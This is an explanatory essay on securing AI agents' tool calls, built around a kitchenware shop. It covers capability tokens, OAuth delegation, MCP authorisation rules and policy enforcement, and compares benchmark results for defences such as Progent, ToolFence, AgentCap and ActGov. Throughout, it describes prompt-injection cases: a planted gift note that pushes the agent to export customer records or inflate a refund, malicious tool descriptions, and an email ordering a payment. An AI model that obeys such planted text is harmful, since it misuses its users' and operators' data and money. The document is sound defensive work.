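The shop can safely disclose the name `export_customers` because knowing the name doesn't grant access, although some other kinds of information do. Saltzer and Schroeder described two kinds of protection system. In a list-oriented system, a guard checks each person's identity against a list of those who may enter. In a ticket-oriented system, the guard admits anyone who has a valid ticket.

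An API key usually works for anyone who has it, however they got it. The same is true of secret links, such as a link that opens a shared document without a login, and of *capability tokens*, unforgeable credentials that permit their holder to perform a specified action. A payment key therefore doesn't belong in a prompt, because anyone who read it there could use it.

Developers do put keys in system prompts. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a blog post from a company that sells login and authorisation software, shows how this can happen with an agent that sends phone notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer makes the key a required parameter of the tool. The model then needs a value for that parameter, so the developer puts the real key in the system prompt. Each step looks reasonable, but the key is now in the model's input for every conversation.

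The remedy is to delete the parameter and have the tool's code fetch the key after the model has chosen the device and the message. The model can still request notifications, but it has no key to reveal. This change does not control who may send what, however. A user could still persuade the model to send a message to a stranger's phone unless the code also checks which devices that user may contact.

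Whether knowing an identifier is enough to use what it refers to depends on whether the server authenticates callers. MCP servers often need to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket. The server creates an identifier, called a handle, and the model includes it in later calls. If the server authenticates callers, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. A server without logins can check only the handle, so anyone who has it can use the basket. Model Context Protocol advises such servers to make handles hard to guess and to let them expire.

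The shop's order numbers, such as K-20417, have one letter and five digits. If the letter never changes, there are only 100,000 possibilities, and a program could try them all in an afternoon. If the shop let people without a login see any order whose number they typed, the number alone would grant access, and it would be easy to guess. The protocol's suggested identifier, a random version 4 UUID, has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values.

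Making a handle random prevents guessing but not leaks. Model Context Protocol describes it as an advantage that the model can see a handle and pass it between tools. On a server without logins, however, anyone who has the handle can use it. Users may extract it from the model's input, and injected instructions may tell the model to send it elsewhere. The risk is small for a shopping basket that expires after a day, but a handle that gave access to customer records would be as dangerous in the model's input as a password.

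The damage a leaked credential can do depends on what it permits. A shop's payment key may cover every payment the shop can make. A capability token could instead permit one refund of at most $38 on order K-20417 within the next ten minutes. A stranger who obtained that token could do little more than issue the customer's refund slightly early.

Tokens this narrow also protect against confused deputies, because the writer of the gift note has no token for an export and can't create one by knowing the tool's name. An issuer can revoke a capability if it hands out access to an intermediary that forwards requests, then switches the intermediary off. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro use this to reject the common objection that capabilities can't be revoked. If the shop's tokens work this way, the shop can cancel a leaked one without changing its payment key.

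### Keeping tools from the model

Hiding a tool from users is different from withholding it from the model. If the shop tells the internal agent not to discuss `export_customers`, the specification remains in the model's input, and a gift note can still lead the model to call the tool while a manager is checking an order. If the runtime omits the specification because the manager asked only about an order, the model has no description of the tool to work from, and users can't extract one from that conversation.

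AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents, has long included a defence of this kind, a *tool filter* that inspects the tool specifications and withholds some of them from the model. Sakib and colleagues tested the filter in a May 2026 study that also shows why a specification can be dangerous before anyone calls the tool.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave agents an extra tool controlled by an attacker. They placed the same malicious text either in the tool's description, which the model receives at the start, or in the result the tool returned. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success stayed the same. Across 13 models and four sets of tasks, the attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time when the text was in the description and 37.5% when it was in the result.

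The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash followed the malicious text 74.6% of the time in descriptions but only 8.8% of the time in tool results. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, at 6.8% in descriptions and 54.9% in results. GPT-5.4 never followed the text in results, but in descriptions the attack succeeded between 18% and 41% of the time, depending on the tasks, so a developer who tested only tool results would have missed the vulnerability.

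The shop writes its own three tool specifications, so its customers can't plant text in them. When an agent uses tools from other people, the specifications could contain planted text. Withholding an unneeded tool then also keeps its specification away from the model.

Sakib and colleagues compared three of AgentDojo's defences, using three models and only the banking tasks:

| Defence | Attacks through results | Attacks through descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
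|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

The filter stopped every attack, while the other two defences did nothing against malicious descriptions. But the filter also stopped most of the useful work. Across three models with 16 banking tasks each, the agents completed 31 of 48 tasks without a defence and 13 with the filter.

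The two zeros probably overstate what a filter can do. Both versions of the attack came through the attacker's own tool. If the filter withheld that tool, the model never received its description and was unlikely to call it and read its result. The gift note is harder to block because it arrives through `find_order`, which the agent needs for almost everything, so a filter can only withhold other tools that the note might lead the model to call. Some of the protection may also have come from the agent doing less of everything, including what the attacker wanted.

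A filter that selects tools for each task may withhold one that the task turns out to need. Suppose a customer asks what happened to her kettle, and the filter selects only `find_order`. The order record shows that the courier reported the kettle broken. The obvious next step is a refund, but the agent has no refund tool. Tasks like this are hard to plan for because the agent learns which tools it needs only after it has started.

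The filter may also keep a tool that the attacker can use. When a manager asks for a refund on an order, the filter has to keep `issue_refund`, so no choice of tools would prevent the gift note from changing the amount. Tool descriptions can also mislead a filter that reads them. *ToolTweak* found that rewriting a tool's description made agents choose it much more often, and the same might happen with a model that selects tools for a filter.

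A smaller drawback of a filter that changes the tools with each task is that the model's host can reuse less of its earlier work, because less of the input stays the same. MCP recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order partly to allow this reuse.

The shop can avoid most of these problems by filtering tools by role, as it does by giving customers a separate agent. No model has to predict which tools a task needs, and customers can still do everything they are permitted to do. For managers, the shop could add the export specification only when a manager opens the export page. If a manager reads a gift note while checking an order, the model that processes the note would then not have the export tool. The runtime should still reject any `export_customers` call from that conversation, in case the model writes the name anyway.

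## Whose authority an agent acts with

The shop can check a tool call against the permissions of the customer in the chat or those of the agent, and one set may allow a call that the other forbids. Programs that act for one party with another party's permissions caused security problems long before language models existed.

### The compiler that erased the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy described an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in its own system directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and named it as the debugging output file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite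 the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A later change let it choose, so a request to write to the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy concluded that the user should hand the compiler a capability for the output file, which identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

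The user did need to know the file's name, but none of the remedies Hardy considers involves hiding it.

The kitchenware shop could build the same flaw into its agent. Suppose the agent reaches the order service through a *service account*, a login that belongs to a program, and this account can read every order. A signed-in customer asks about order K-20418, which belongs to someone else. The model puts the number in a `find_order` call, the runtime forwards it, and the order service returns the order because the agent's account may read it. This can happen even if the model follows the shop's prompt perfectly, because the prompt limits refunds to a customer's own orders but doesn't limit lookups.

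### Three credentials and two requests

The shop can choose among three kinds of credential for its agent, and two requests show how they differ. The first is the customer's question about K-20418. In the second, a manager asks about an order whose gift note contains a planted instruction, and the model calls `export_customers`. The manager is allowed to export records but hasn't asked to. The comparison assumes that the order service handles both requests and that the runtime adds no checks of its own.

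If the agent uses one shared service account, the order service receives only the agent's identity. The account allows exports because managers need them, so the service has no grounds to refuse a request to read order K-20418 or export the customer list. Its log records that the agent did both. To find out who was in the chat, the shop has to match the log's times against its chat records, which is difficult if a hundred people were chatting at once. Separate accounts for the customers' agent and the managers' agent would prevent customers from exporting the list, but any customer could still read any order.

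The runtime could instead forward the credential that each person received when signing in. The order service then treats the request as the customer's own and refuses to show her K-20418. But it also treats the export as the manager's own and allows it, because she has permission to export. The log records that the manager exported the customer list and doesn't show that an agent was involved.

The third choice is a delegated credential that names both the person and the agent and covers only the current task. While the agent answers the manager's question, its credential lets it read orders on her behalf. The order service refuses the export because the credential doesn't cover exports. The log records that the agent attempted one during an order lookup, which could help the shop trace the attempt to the gift note.

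| | Shared service account | User's own credential | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the order service receives | The agent | The user | The user and the agent |
| Customer asks for a stranger's order | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Gift note sets off an export in a manager's chat | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| What the log records | The agent did it | The user did it | The agent did it, or tried to, for the user |

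The delegated credential permits only what appears in all three of these sets:

allowed = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The shared account uses only the second set and the user's own credential only the first.

The runtime should decide what authority the task needs, based on something the gift note can't influence, such as the page the manager opened. If the model decided, instructions in the note could lead it to request more than the task needs. The shop still has to check arguments such as a refund's amount separately.

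A shared account can be safe if the runtime checks every call against the signed-in person's permissions. But if the runtime allows a call it should have blocked, the order service can't catch the error.

### What a delegated credential contains

Developers usually build delegated credentials with OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf without sharing their password. An *authorisation server* issues the program an *access token*, which the program sends with each request. The token carries *scopes*, short strings such as `orders:read` that name kinds of access. Each service defines its own scopes.

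A program that already has a customer's token can trade it for a narrower one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how this works:

1. The runtime sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It can add an *actor token*, which identifies the agent.
2. It names the service where it will use the new token and the scopes it wants.
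3. The authorisation server checks the tokens against its policy, then issues a new token or refuses.

The shop's new token might contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-5521",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791381660
}
```

The first two fields name the customer and the agent acting for her. `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The last two fields give the issue and expiry times in seconds. This token lasts one minute, like the one in Jones and colleagues' example.

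The `act` field matters because the standard supports both *delegation*, in which the agent keeps its own identity, and *impersonation*, in which the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether the new token names both parties. A shop that adopts token exchange without requiring the `act` field may end up with the same misleading log it would get by forwarding the customer's credential.

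A token request that lists several scopes and several services can also grant more than the developer meant, because Jones and colleagues explain that it covers every listed scope at every listed service. Suppose an agent needs to read from the order service and write to the payment service. If the runtime requests one token with `read` and `write` for both services, it gets four rights, including the right to change orders. Two separate tokens would give it only the two rights it needs.

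Short lifetimes matter because the exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. If a manager leaves the company and the shop cancels her original token, any token the agent has already obtained in exchange for it keeps working until it expires, unless the shop has built a way to cancel that too. Like an API key, an ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. Surapani and colleagues describe tokens that require the sender to prove possession of a key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful but doesn't show that the model chose the call for a purpose anyone approved.

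`orders:read` doesn't specify whose orders can be read, so the order service still has to look up who placed K-20418. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls it a common mistake for a server to rely on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic. Surapani and colleagues point to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can add structured details of a transaction. The shop could use it to specify a refund of up to $38 on K-20417. Someone would still have to translate each request into those fields, which is easy for "she would like her $38 back" but much harder for "sort out this week's complaints".

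### Handing work to another agent

The chain gets longer when one agent gives part of its task to another. Surapani and colleagues' hierarchy of principals has five layers, which might look like this in the shop:

| Layer | Principal | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The manager in the chat |
| 1 | Operator | The shop |
| 2 | Orchestrator, the agent that plans the work | The managers' agent |
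| 3 | Sub-agent | An agent it starts to summarise damage claims |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The order and payment services |

At each hand-off, the recipient should get no more authority than the sender had, and preferably less. The managers' agent may be able to issue refunds, but the sub-agent only has to read claims, so its token should contain only `orders:read`.

Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen when an agent delegates work without passing on the user's limits. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance sub-agent but doesn't specify that the task is read-only. The payment service accepts the sub-agent's request because it comes with a valid credential for payments. Every program in the chain has a genuine identity, but the user authorised only a summary.

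The hierarchy treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority. This suits a personal assistant better than the shop, where a customer has no right to the shop's money to delegate. The shop grants her the refund under its own rules, so the payment service needs evidence of the shop's permission as well as her request. Surapani and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that an operator's policy may forbid what a user asks for.

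With token exchange, the runtime can request a narrower token from the authorisation server before each hand-off. Surapani and colleagues describe two kinds of token that the holder can narrow directly. The holder of a *macaroon* can add restrictions such as a time limit or a single recipient. Biscuits are similar, and each block added to one can only reduce its permissions. Both depend on the receiving service being able to interpret the restrictions. If the shop adds "only for order K-20417" and the payment service doesn't use order numbers, the restriction won't work.

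Different companies' services may also record the chain differently. The `act` field can represent a series of actors, but McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use it across token types. McGuinness proposes one in an individual draft that is not yet a standard. Until companies agree on a format, the shop can keep a full chain more easily within its own systems than when a payment company's systems are involved.

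Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this ability. The figure doesn't support that inference, because the other 72% could include organisations that can trace actions in most of their environments.

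### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP has its own rules for tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, makes authorisation optional, so a tool server can comply with the protocol without it. Servers that use it over the web should follow the specification, which applies the OAuth ideas above:

- The agent's software must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token.
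- It must send the token with every request, and never as part of the web address.
- The server must reject expired tokens and tokens meant for any other service.
- The server must not forward the token it received to another service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server calling another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server. It recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

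The shop's tool server could forward a customer's token to the payment company with little code, but the payment company might then assume that the server had already checked the token, and might log the request under the wrong program. Model Context Protocol also warns that someone with a stolen token could take data through such a server.

These rules don't require the separate token used at the next hand-off to name the customer. The shop's server could check her token correctly, then call the payment company with a service account that can refund any order. That would comply with the ban on forwarding, but the server, like Hardy's compiler, could still use its own authority to carry out a request the customer had no right to make. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the blog tianpan.co, made much the same complaint in May, that the protocol forbids forwarding but leaves developers to invent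 the delegation. The July rules still don't prescribe a method, although they require servers to take all necessary steps to avoid returning data to unauthorised parties. The shop could meet that requirement by checking who owns the order before it uses the service account.

The protocol also lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more later, which it calls *step-up authorisation*. If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server should return an error that names the scope, and software acting for a user should then try to obtain a new token. A manager's chat could start with `orders:read` and request `customers:export` only when she wants the customer list. If text in a gift note triggered the export request instead, the unexpected consent screen would give her a chance to stop it.

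The new token should include the scopes the software requested before as well as the new one, so that the software keeps the access it still needs. After a genuine export, however, the agent can export again without another consent screen until the token expires, and an instruction in a gift note it reads during that time could cause it to do so. The shop can prevent this by using the export token for one call and then discarding it. It should also leave `customers:export` off its list of basic scopes, because software that gets no guidance on which scopes to request will ask for everything on that list.

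One rule deals specifically with confused deputies. Some MCP servers act as a *proxy*, connecting many programs to another company's service under a single fixed identity. Suppose a user approves the proxy for one program, and the other company stores that approval in her browser. An attacker can then register his own program with the proxy and send her a link. The other company recognises the proxy and skips its consent screen, and the attacker gains access to her account. The proxy must therefore get her consent for each program before it forwards a request.

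### What cloud providers offer

Cloud providers supply some of these controls ready-made. Surapani and colleagues consider the big providers' permission systems the closest thing in current use to a check on each tool call. They report that Amazon Web Services has permissions that restrict which groups of actions an agent built on its Bedrock service can invoke, that Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Builder gives tools OAuth scopes and ties credentials to individual tools, and that Microsoft's Azure verifies which program is running and limits its access by role.

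These controls could stop the shop's customer agent from calling `export_customers`, but Surapani and colleagues list four things that are still missing. An agent's credential doesn't record which user's task justifies a call. The service that receives the call gets the agent's identity but not what the human delegated to it, so the order service would receive the support agent's request for K-20418 without any record of which customer had asked. Permissions name technical actions, such as reading an order, instead of what the user wants done. They also don't depend on what the agent has already read or changed.

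This assessment deserves some caution because the paper is a narrative review of 89 sources that doesn't claim systematic coverage, and its passage on the three providers cites no product documentation. It also seems too sweeping about Google, since an OAuth token granted by a user would normally let the receiving service identify that user. The point about tasks is more convincing, because an ordinary OAuth scope doesn't record the purpose of a request either. Cloud products change quickly, so a developer should read the provider's current documentation and check whether a test request contains the customer's identity when it reaches the order service.

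### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, gives firmer advice on privilege than on identity. It recommends limiting an agent's actions and resources to what is strictly necessary. It lists least-privilege access controls among the established practices for companies deploying agents, along with isolated environments, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. It also favours fixed limits on tools and actions, set outside the model's reasoning so that manipulated input can't override them.

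According to the brief, identity is an open question, and OAuth and similar systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal, either a person or a machine. This fairly describes how many companies use them, but token exchange can already name both a person and an agent in one token. The assumption of predictable software is the harder problem, because an agent may decide halfway through a task that it needs a tool nobody expected.

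The Frontier Model Forum also describes granting permissions only for a specific task and revoking them immediately afterwards as promising, but leaves the idea for further research. This could be inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The shop's case is easier, since most of its tasks last one conversation and need one or two tools.

The brief also discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The managers' agent already has access to customer records and reads untrusted gift notes, so under this rule the shop shouldn't let it email outside addresses. But the rule is aimed at data theft. An agent that read gift notes and issued refunds without access to private data would comply, and instructions in a note could still make it refund $380 instead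 of $38.

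## Checking each tool call before it runs

A delegated credential can block an unrequested export, but one that permits refunds will probably allow a $380 refund as well as a $38 one. To catch a wrong amount, software has to read each call and check it against the shop's rules before letting it run. This check happens at a *policy enforcement point*, which in the shop belongs in the runtime, between the model's output and the tools.

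A system prompt can't serve as the enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues give three reasons: a model doesn't follow instructions every time, nobody can verify its behaviour against every input an attacker might write, and it leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor to inspect. They still want the model to apply the rules as a first filter, so that the enforcement point has fewer forbidden calls to reject.

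### From a proposed call to a log entry

For each call the model proposes, the runtime goes through six steps:

1. Intercept the call before it reaches the tool.
2. Check the tool's name and the arguments against the specification.
3. Attach the signed-in account and the state of the session, such as which page the user opened and what the shop has already refunded.
4. Evaluate the policy.
5. Allow the call, deny it, or hold it and ask a person.
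6. Log the call, the account, the decision and the rule behind it.

Step 2 catches a missing order number or an amount written in words, but not much else. It would accept $380 instead of $38, because both are valid numbers.

The facts in step 3 have to come from the runtime's own records, not from arguments the model wrote.

A policy that counts refunds can miss one when a single model response contains two refund calls. If the runtime checks both calls before running either, neither check counts the other refund. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, avoids this by deducting the call from the quota and using up any approval before the tool runs. The shop could do the same by reserving the money as soon as a call passes. If the payment service reported a failure, the runtime would release the money. If the service never answered, the runtime would have to keep the money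 reserved until someone found out whether the customer had been paid.

When a tool call needs a person's approval, the runtime should show the order number and amount from the call itself, not the model's summary of them. The approval should cover only that order and amount, and be valid only once. Otherwise, an approval for $60 could be used to release $400. Even a well-designed approval step depends on the reviewer's judgment. *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and prevents its reuse, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

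When the runtime denies a tool call, it returns the reason to the model so that the agent can explain it to the customer and continue with the rest of her request.

### Why the service should check again

The refund function and the payment service should repeat the important checks, because requests can reach them without passing through the runtime's checks. The staff page sends requests directly, and a script written for last year's product recall might too. A developer could also add a tool and forget to route it through the enforcement point.

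A call may also wait an hour for approval after the check, and a colleague may refund the same order by hand before the payment goes out.

If the runtime and the service each miss one forbidden call in 50, and the misses are independent, only one in 2,500 will get past both. But if both read the order's owner from the same faulty record, they will make the same mistake. The payment service knows how much the customer's card was charged, so it can add its own check by refusing to refund more than that.

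### A policy for the shop

The shop's runtime could use the policy below. It checks the rules in each tool's block from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches.

```
account = whoever signed in to this session
order   = the shop's own record for the order number in the call
total   = amount in the call, plus earlier refunds and
          reservations on the same order

find_order
    deny   if there is no such order
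    deny   if account is a customer who did not place the order
    allow  otherwise

issue_refund
    deny   if there is no such order, or the amount is zero or less
    deny   if account is a customer who did not place the order
    deny   if total is more than the customer paid
    ask    staff if total is over $50, unless they have already
           approved this amount on this order
    allow  otherwise

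export_customers
    allow  if account is a manager who opened the export page
    deny   otherwise

any other tool
    deny
```

Suppose a customer has bought a $460 set of pans on order K-20583, and one handle is loose. She asks for $40 back, and the model calls `issue_refund` with her order number and that amount. The order exists, she placed it, and the refund total is $40, so the runtime allows the call.

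She then writes that the rest of the set arrived dented and that staff have agreed to refund another $400. Her message leads the model to make the call. The refund would bring the total to $440, which is less than she paid but more than $50, so the runtime checks the shop's records for an approval. It finds none, holds the call and sends the order number and amount to staff.

Finally, she asks for $40 on order K-20584, which she says is her sister's. The model makes this call too, but the runtime denies it because the order belongs to another customer's account.

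| Check | $40 on her own order | $400 on the same order | $40 on another customer's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she place the order? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the total within the price? | Yes, $40 of $460 | Yes, $440 of $460 | Not checked |
| Is the total over $50? | No | Yes, with no approval | Not checked |
| Outcome | Allowed | Sent to staff | Denied |

The model proposed all three calls, but whether it accepted the customer's claims had no effect on the outcomes. Publishing the policy wouldn't affect them either. The runtime checks each call against her login, the order records and the approvals that staff have entered, none of which she can change by reading the rules. She would learn that the $50 limit covers the whole order, so requesting ten $40 refunds wouldn't work. A rule that depends on secrecy, such as how many damage claims trigger a review, can stay in the refund function.

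The same policy also helps with the gift note. If a manager asks for a $38 refund and an instruction in the note raises it to $380, the runtime holds the call for review, and the reviewer may notice the extra zero. But if the manager asks for $8 and the note raises it to $48, the policy allows the refund because $48 is an ordinary amount. Only a comparison with the manager's request would show that it is wrong.

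### Rules that change with the task

The shop can write one policy and use it for months, since its agent has three tools and handles a few kinds of request. A personal assistant may have dozens of tools, and the calls it needs depend on what its user asks for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model write the policy for each task and ordinary software enforce it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

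In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model that maintains the policy proposes adding permission to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

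Progent applies a policy change automatically if it only removes permissions. If the change adds any, someone or something has to approve it. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, determines which kind of change it is. Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the policy model responds by proposing a permission to do so. The solver still classifies the new permission as an addition, so it doesn't take effect without approval. Developers who copy this scheme should also require approval for swapping one permitted recipient for another, since a swap adds a permission while removing one.

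In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful with Progent on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy changes needed approval. Progent lets developers deny all such changes, send them to a person or approve them automatically. Automatic approval would remove the protection against a policy model that an attacker has manipulated.

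### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) want to rely less on human approval because people accept the vast majority of permission requests. Their system compiles a policy before the agent reads any outside content. A separate model receives only the user's request and a list of tools the developer has reviewed, so text in an email or an order note can't influence the initial policy.

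The reviewed list, or *pinned manifest*, records each tool's parameters, its type of effect, and which arguments are sensitive. The agent may receive a different list, with descriptions written by outsiders. A malicious description might lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it can't add a permission to the policy.

For each tool the task needs, ToolFence's policy gives the number of permitted uses and assigns every argument to one of three types:

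- A *fixed* argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A *derived* argument must come from the output of a particular tool, which the agent must already have called in this session.
- The model may choose a *free* argument, because it isn't sensitive.

If the shop's manager asks for an $8 refund on order K-20417, her request fixes both the order number and the amount, so a call for $48 fails regardless of what the gift note contains. If she asks the agent to refund the price of the kettle, the amount has to come from the order record. The policy should then name the price field, because a policy that accepted any number in the record would also accept one from the gift note.

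The compiled policy sometimes omits a step that the task needs. Another isolated model then reviews the missing permission and may add it. The agent has to propose the call again, and ToolFence's software checks the new call's arguments before running it.

### Signed tokens and the source of an argument

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines the enforcement point with the capability tokens described earlier. A policy engine checks each call the model proposes and, if the call passes, issues a signed token for that action. As a second check, a separate gateway verifies the token just before the call reaches the tool.

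Their sample policy for a banking agent contains this rule, shown here in part:

```
grant send_money {
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent can get it only if it already holds a valid token for looking up the balance. The model generates the stated purpose of the call, so AgentCap doesn't treat that purpose as evidence of good behaviour. It only checks that the policy permits the purpose for this tool.

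The last line deals with *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from. Developers label the user's request and certain fields in tool results as trusted, and free text such as messages as untrusted. AgentCap rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. The shop could apply the same rule to refund amounts, rejecting $48 if it appeared only in the gift note but allowing $38 because it appears in the order's price field. ToolFence is stricter than AgentCap, which accepts a value from any trusted source, because it requires the amount to come from the particular source that the request calls for.

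The `trust` line refers to a score that AgentCap keeps for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and every denied call multiplies it by 0.7. After three denials, the score is 0.274 and AgentCap cuts the agent off from its tools. This could contain a hijacked agent, but someone could also disrupt an honest one by planting an instruction just to cause a denial. With the sample rule's threshold of 0.8, one denied call would stop all payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions, because each action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

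AgentCap can also check a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because the rules on which permissions an agent must hold contradicted the rules on which ones it may not hold together.

### Letting a model report facts but not decide

Some rules depend on facts that are hard for software to look up, such as whether a calendar entry is related to the user's task. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model supply such facts, but only by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Ordinary software then applies the policy to those answers.

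ActGov's policy has three layers. *Task permissions* limit the agent to the tools and resources the user's request requires. *Hard invariants*, such as a ban on sending login details to an untrusted website, apply to every task. *Procedural obligations* require a further step before some calls can run, such as a person's approval when it's unclear where an argument came from.

Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool specifications, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of facts that the draft rules allow but a safety requirement forbids. When it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final rules, which stay fixed once the agent is running.

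The solver guarantees that the rules are applied correctly, but not that the facts it receives are true. In ActGov, a language model helps classify whether an argument came from the user, a trusted document or injected text. If the attacker's text misleads the model into labeling the stranger's account number as the user's choice, the rules will allow the payment. AgentCap and ToolFence instead compare the values in software, which is harder to fool but may miss a value that the agent has reworded or calculated.

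### Results with and without the defences

The tests of ToolFence, AgentCap and ActGov cover a range of attacks. InjecAgent plants instructions in tool results, and MCPTox plants them in tool descriptions. AgentLAB spreads its attack over many records that the agent reads during a long task. AgentDyn uses open-ended tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from third parties and ignore others. This table shows selected results. The middle columns give the figure without the defence, then the figure with it. The last column covers tasks with no attack and is in percentage points.

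| Defence, benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, AgentDojo, Qwen3-Max | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% | −2.0 |
| ToolFence, Agent Security Bench, Qwen3-Max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% | −4.3 |
| ToolFence, MCPTox, Qwen3-Max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 43.4% → 56.2% | −1.8 |
| ToolFence, AgentLAB, Qwen3-Max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 35.1% → 50.3% | −1.3 |
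| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 |
| ActGov, AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 83.9% → 71.3% | −12.3 |
| ActGov, AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 72.9% → 51.1% | −16.7 |

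Every defence greatly reduced attack success, but the figures don't show which is best because the tests used different models and attacks. As a result, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against undefended agents ranged from 6% to 46%. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, few attacks succeeded even without ActGov, and adding it blocked a good deal of legitimate work. ActGov blocked less legitimate work on some other models, and on AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-Flash completed as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. ToolFence's tests also covered Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 27B, and no AgentDojo attack succeeded against any of them with ToolFence in place.

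The defences also needed different amounts of preparation. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the tool schemas and the benchmark's own task descriptions, then left them unchanged during the tests. This setup is a reasonable model of a shop whose developers know what customers ask for, but a weaker model of an assistant that gets requests its developers didn't expect.

ActGov's results depend heavily on this preparation. For its main policies, GPT-5.5 drafted rules from half of the attack cases in each benchmark, and people reviewed them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under AgentDyn's own policy and 77% with no defence. A shop that added a fourth tool would need to add rules for it.

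Progent needs no policy written in advance, but it did worse in later tests by the developers of competing systems. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap and about 81% with no defence. They found that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the policy model had anticipated. Zhang and colleagues' results varied widely with the model:

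| Model and benchmark | Ordinary tasks, no defence | With Progent | With ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentDojo | 87.8% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 65.3% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentDyn | 76.7% | 21.7% | 60.0% |

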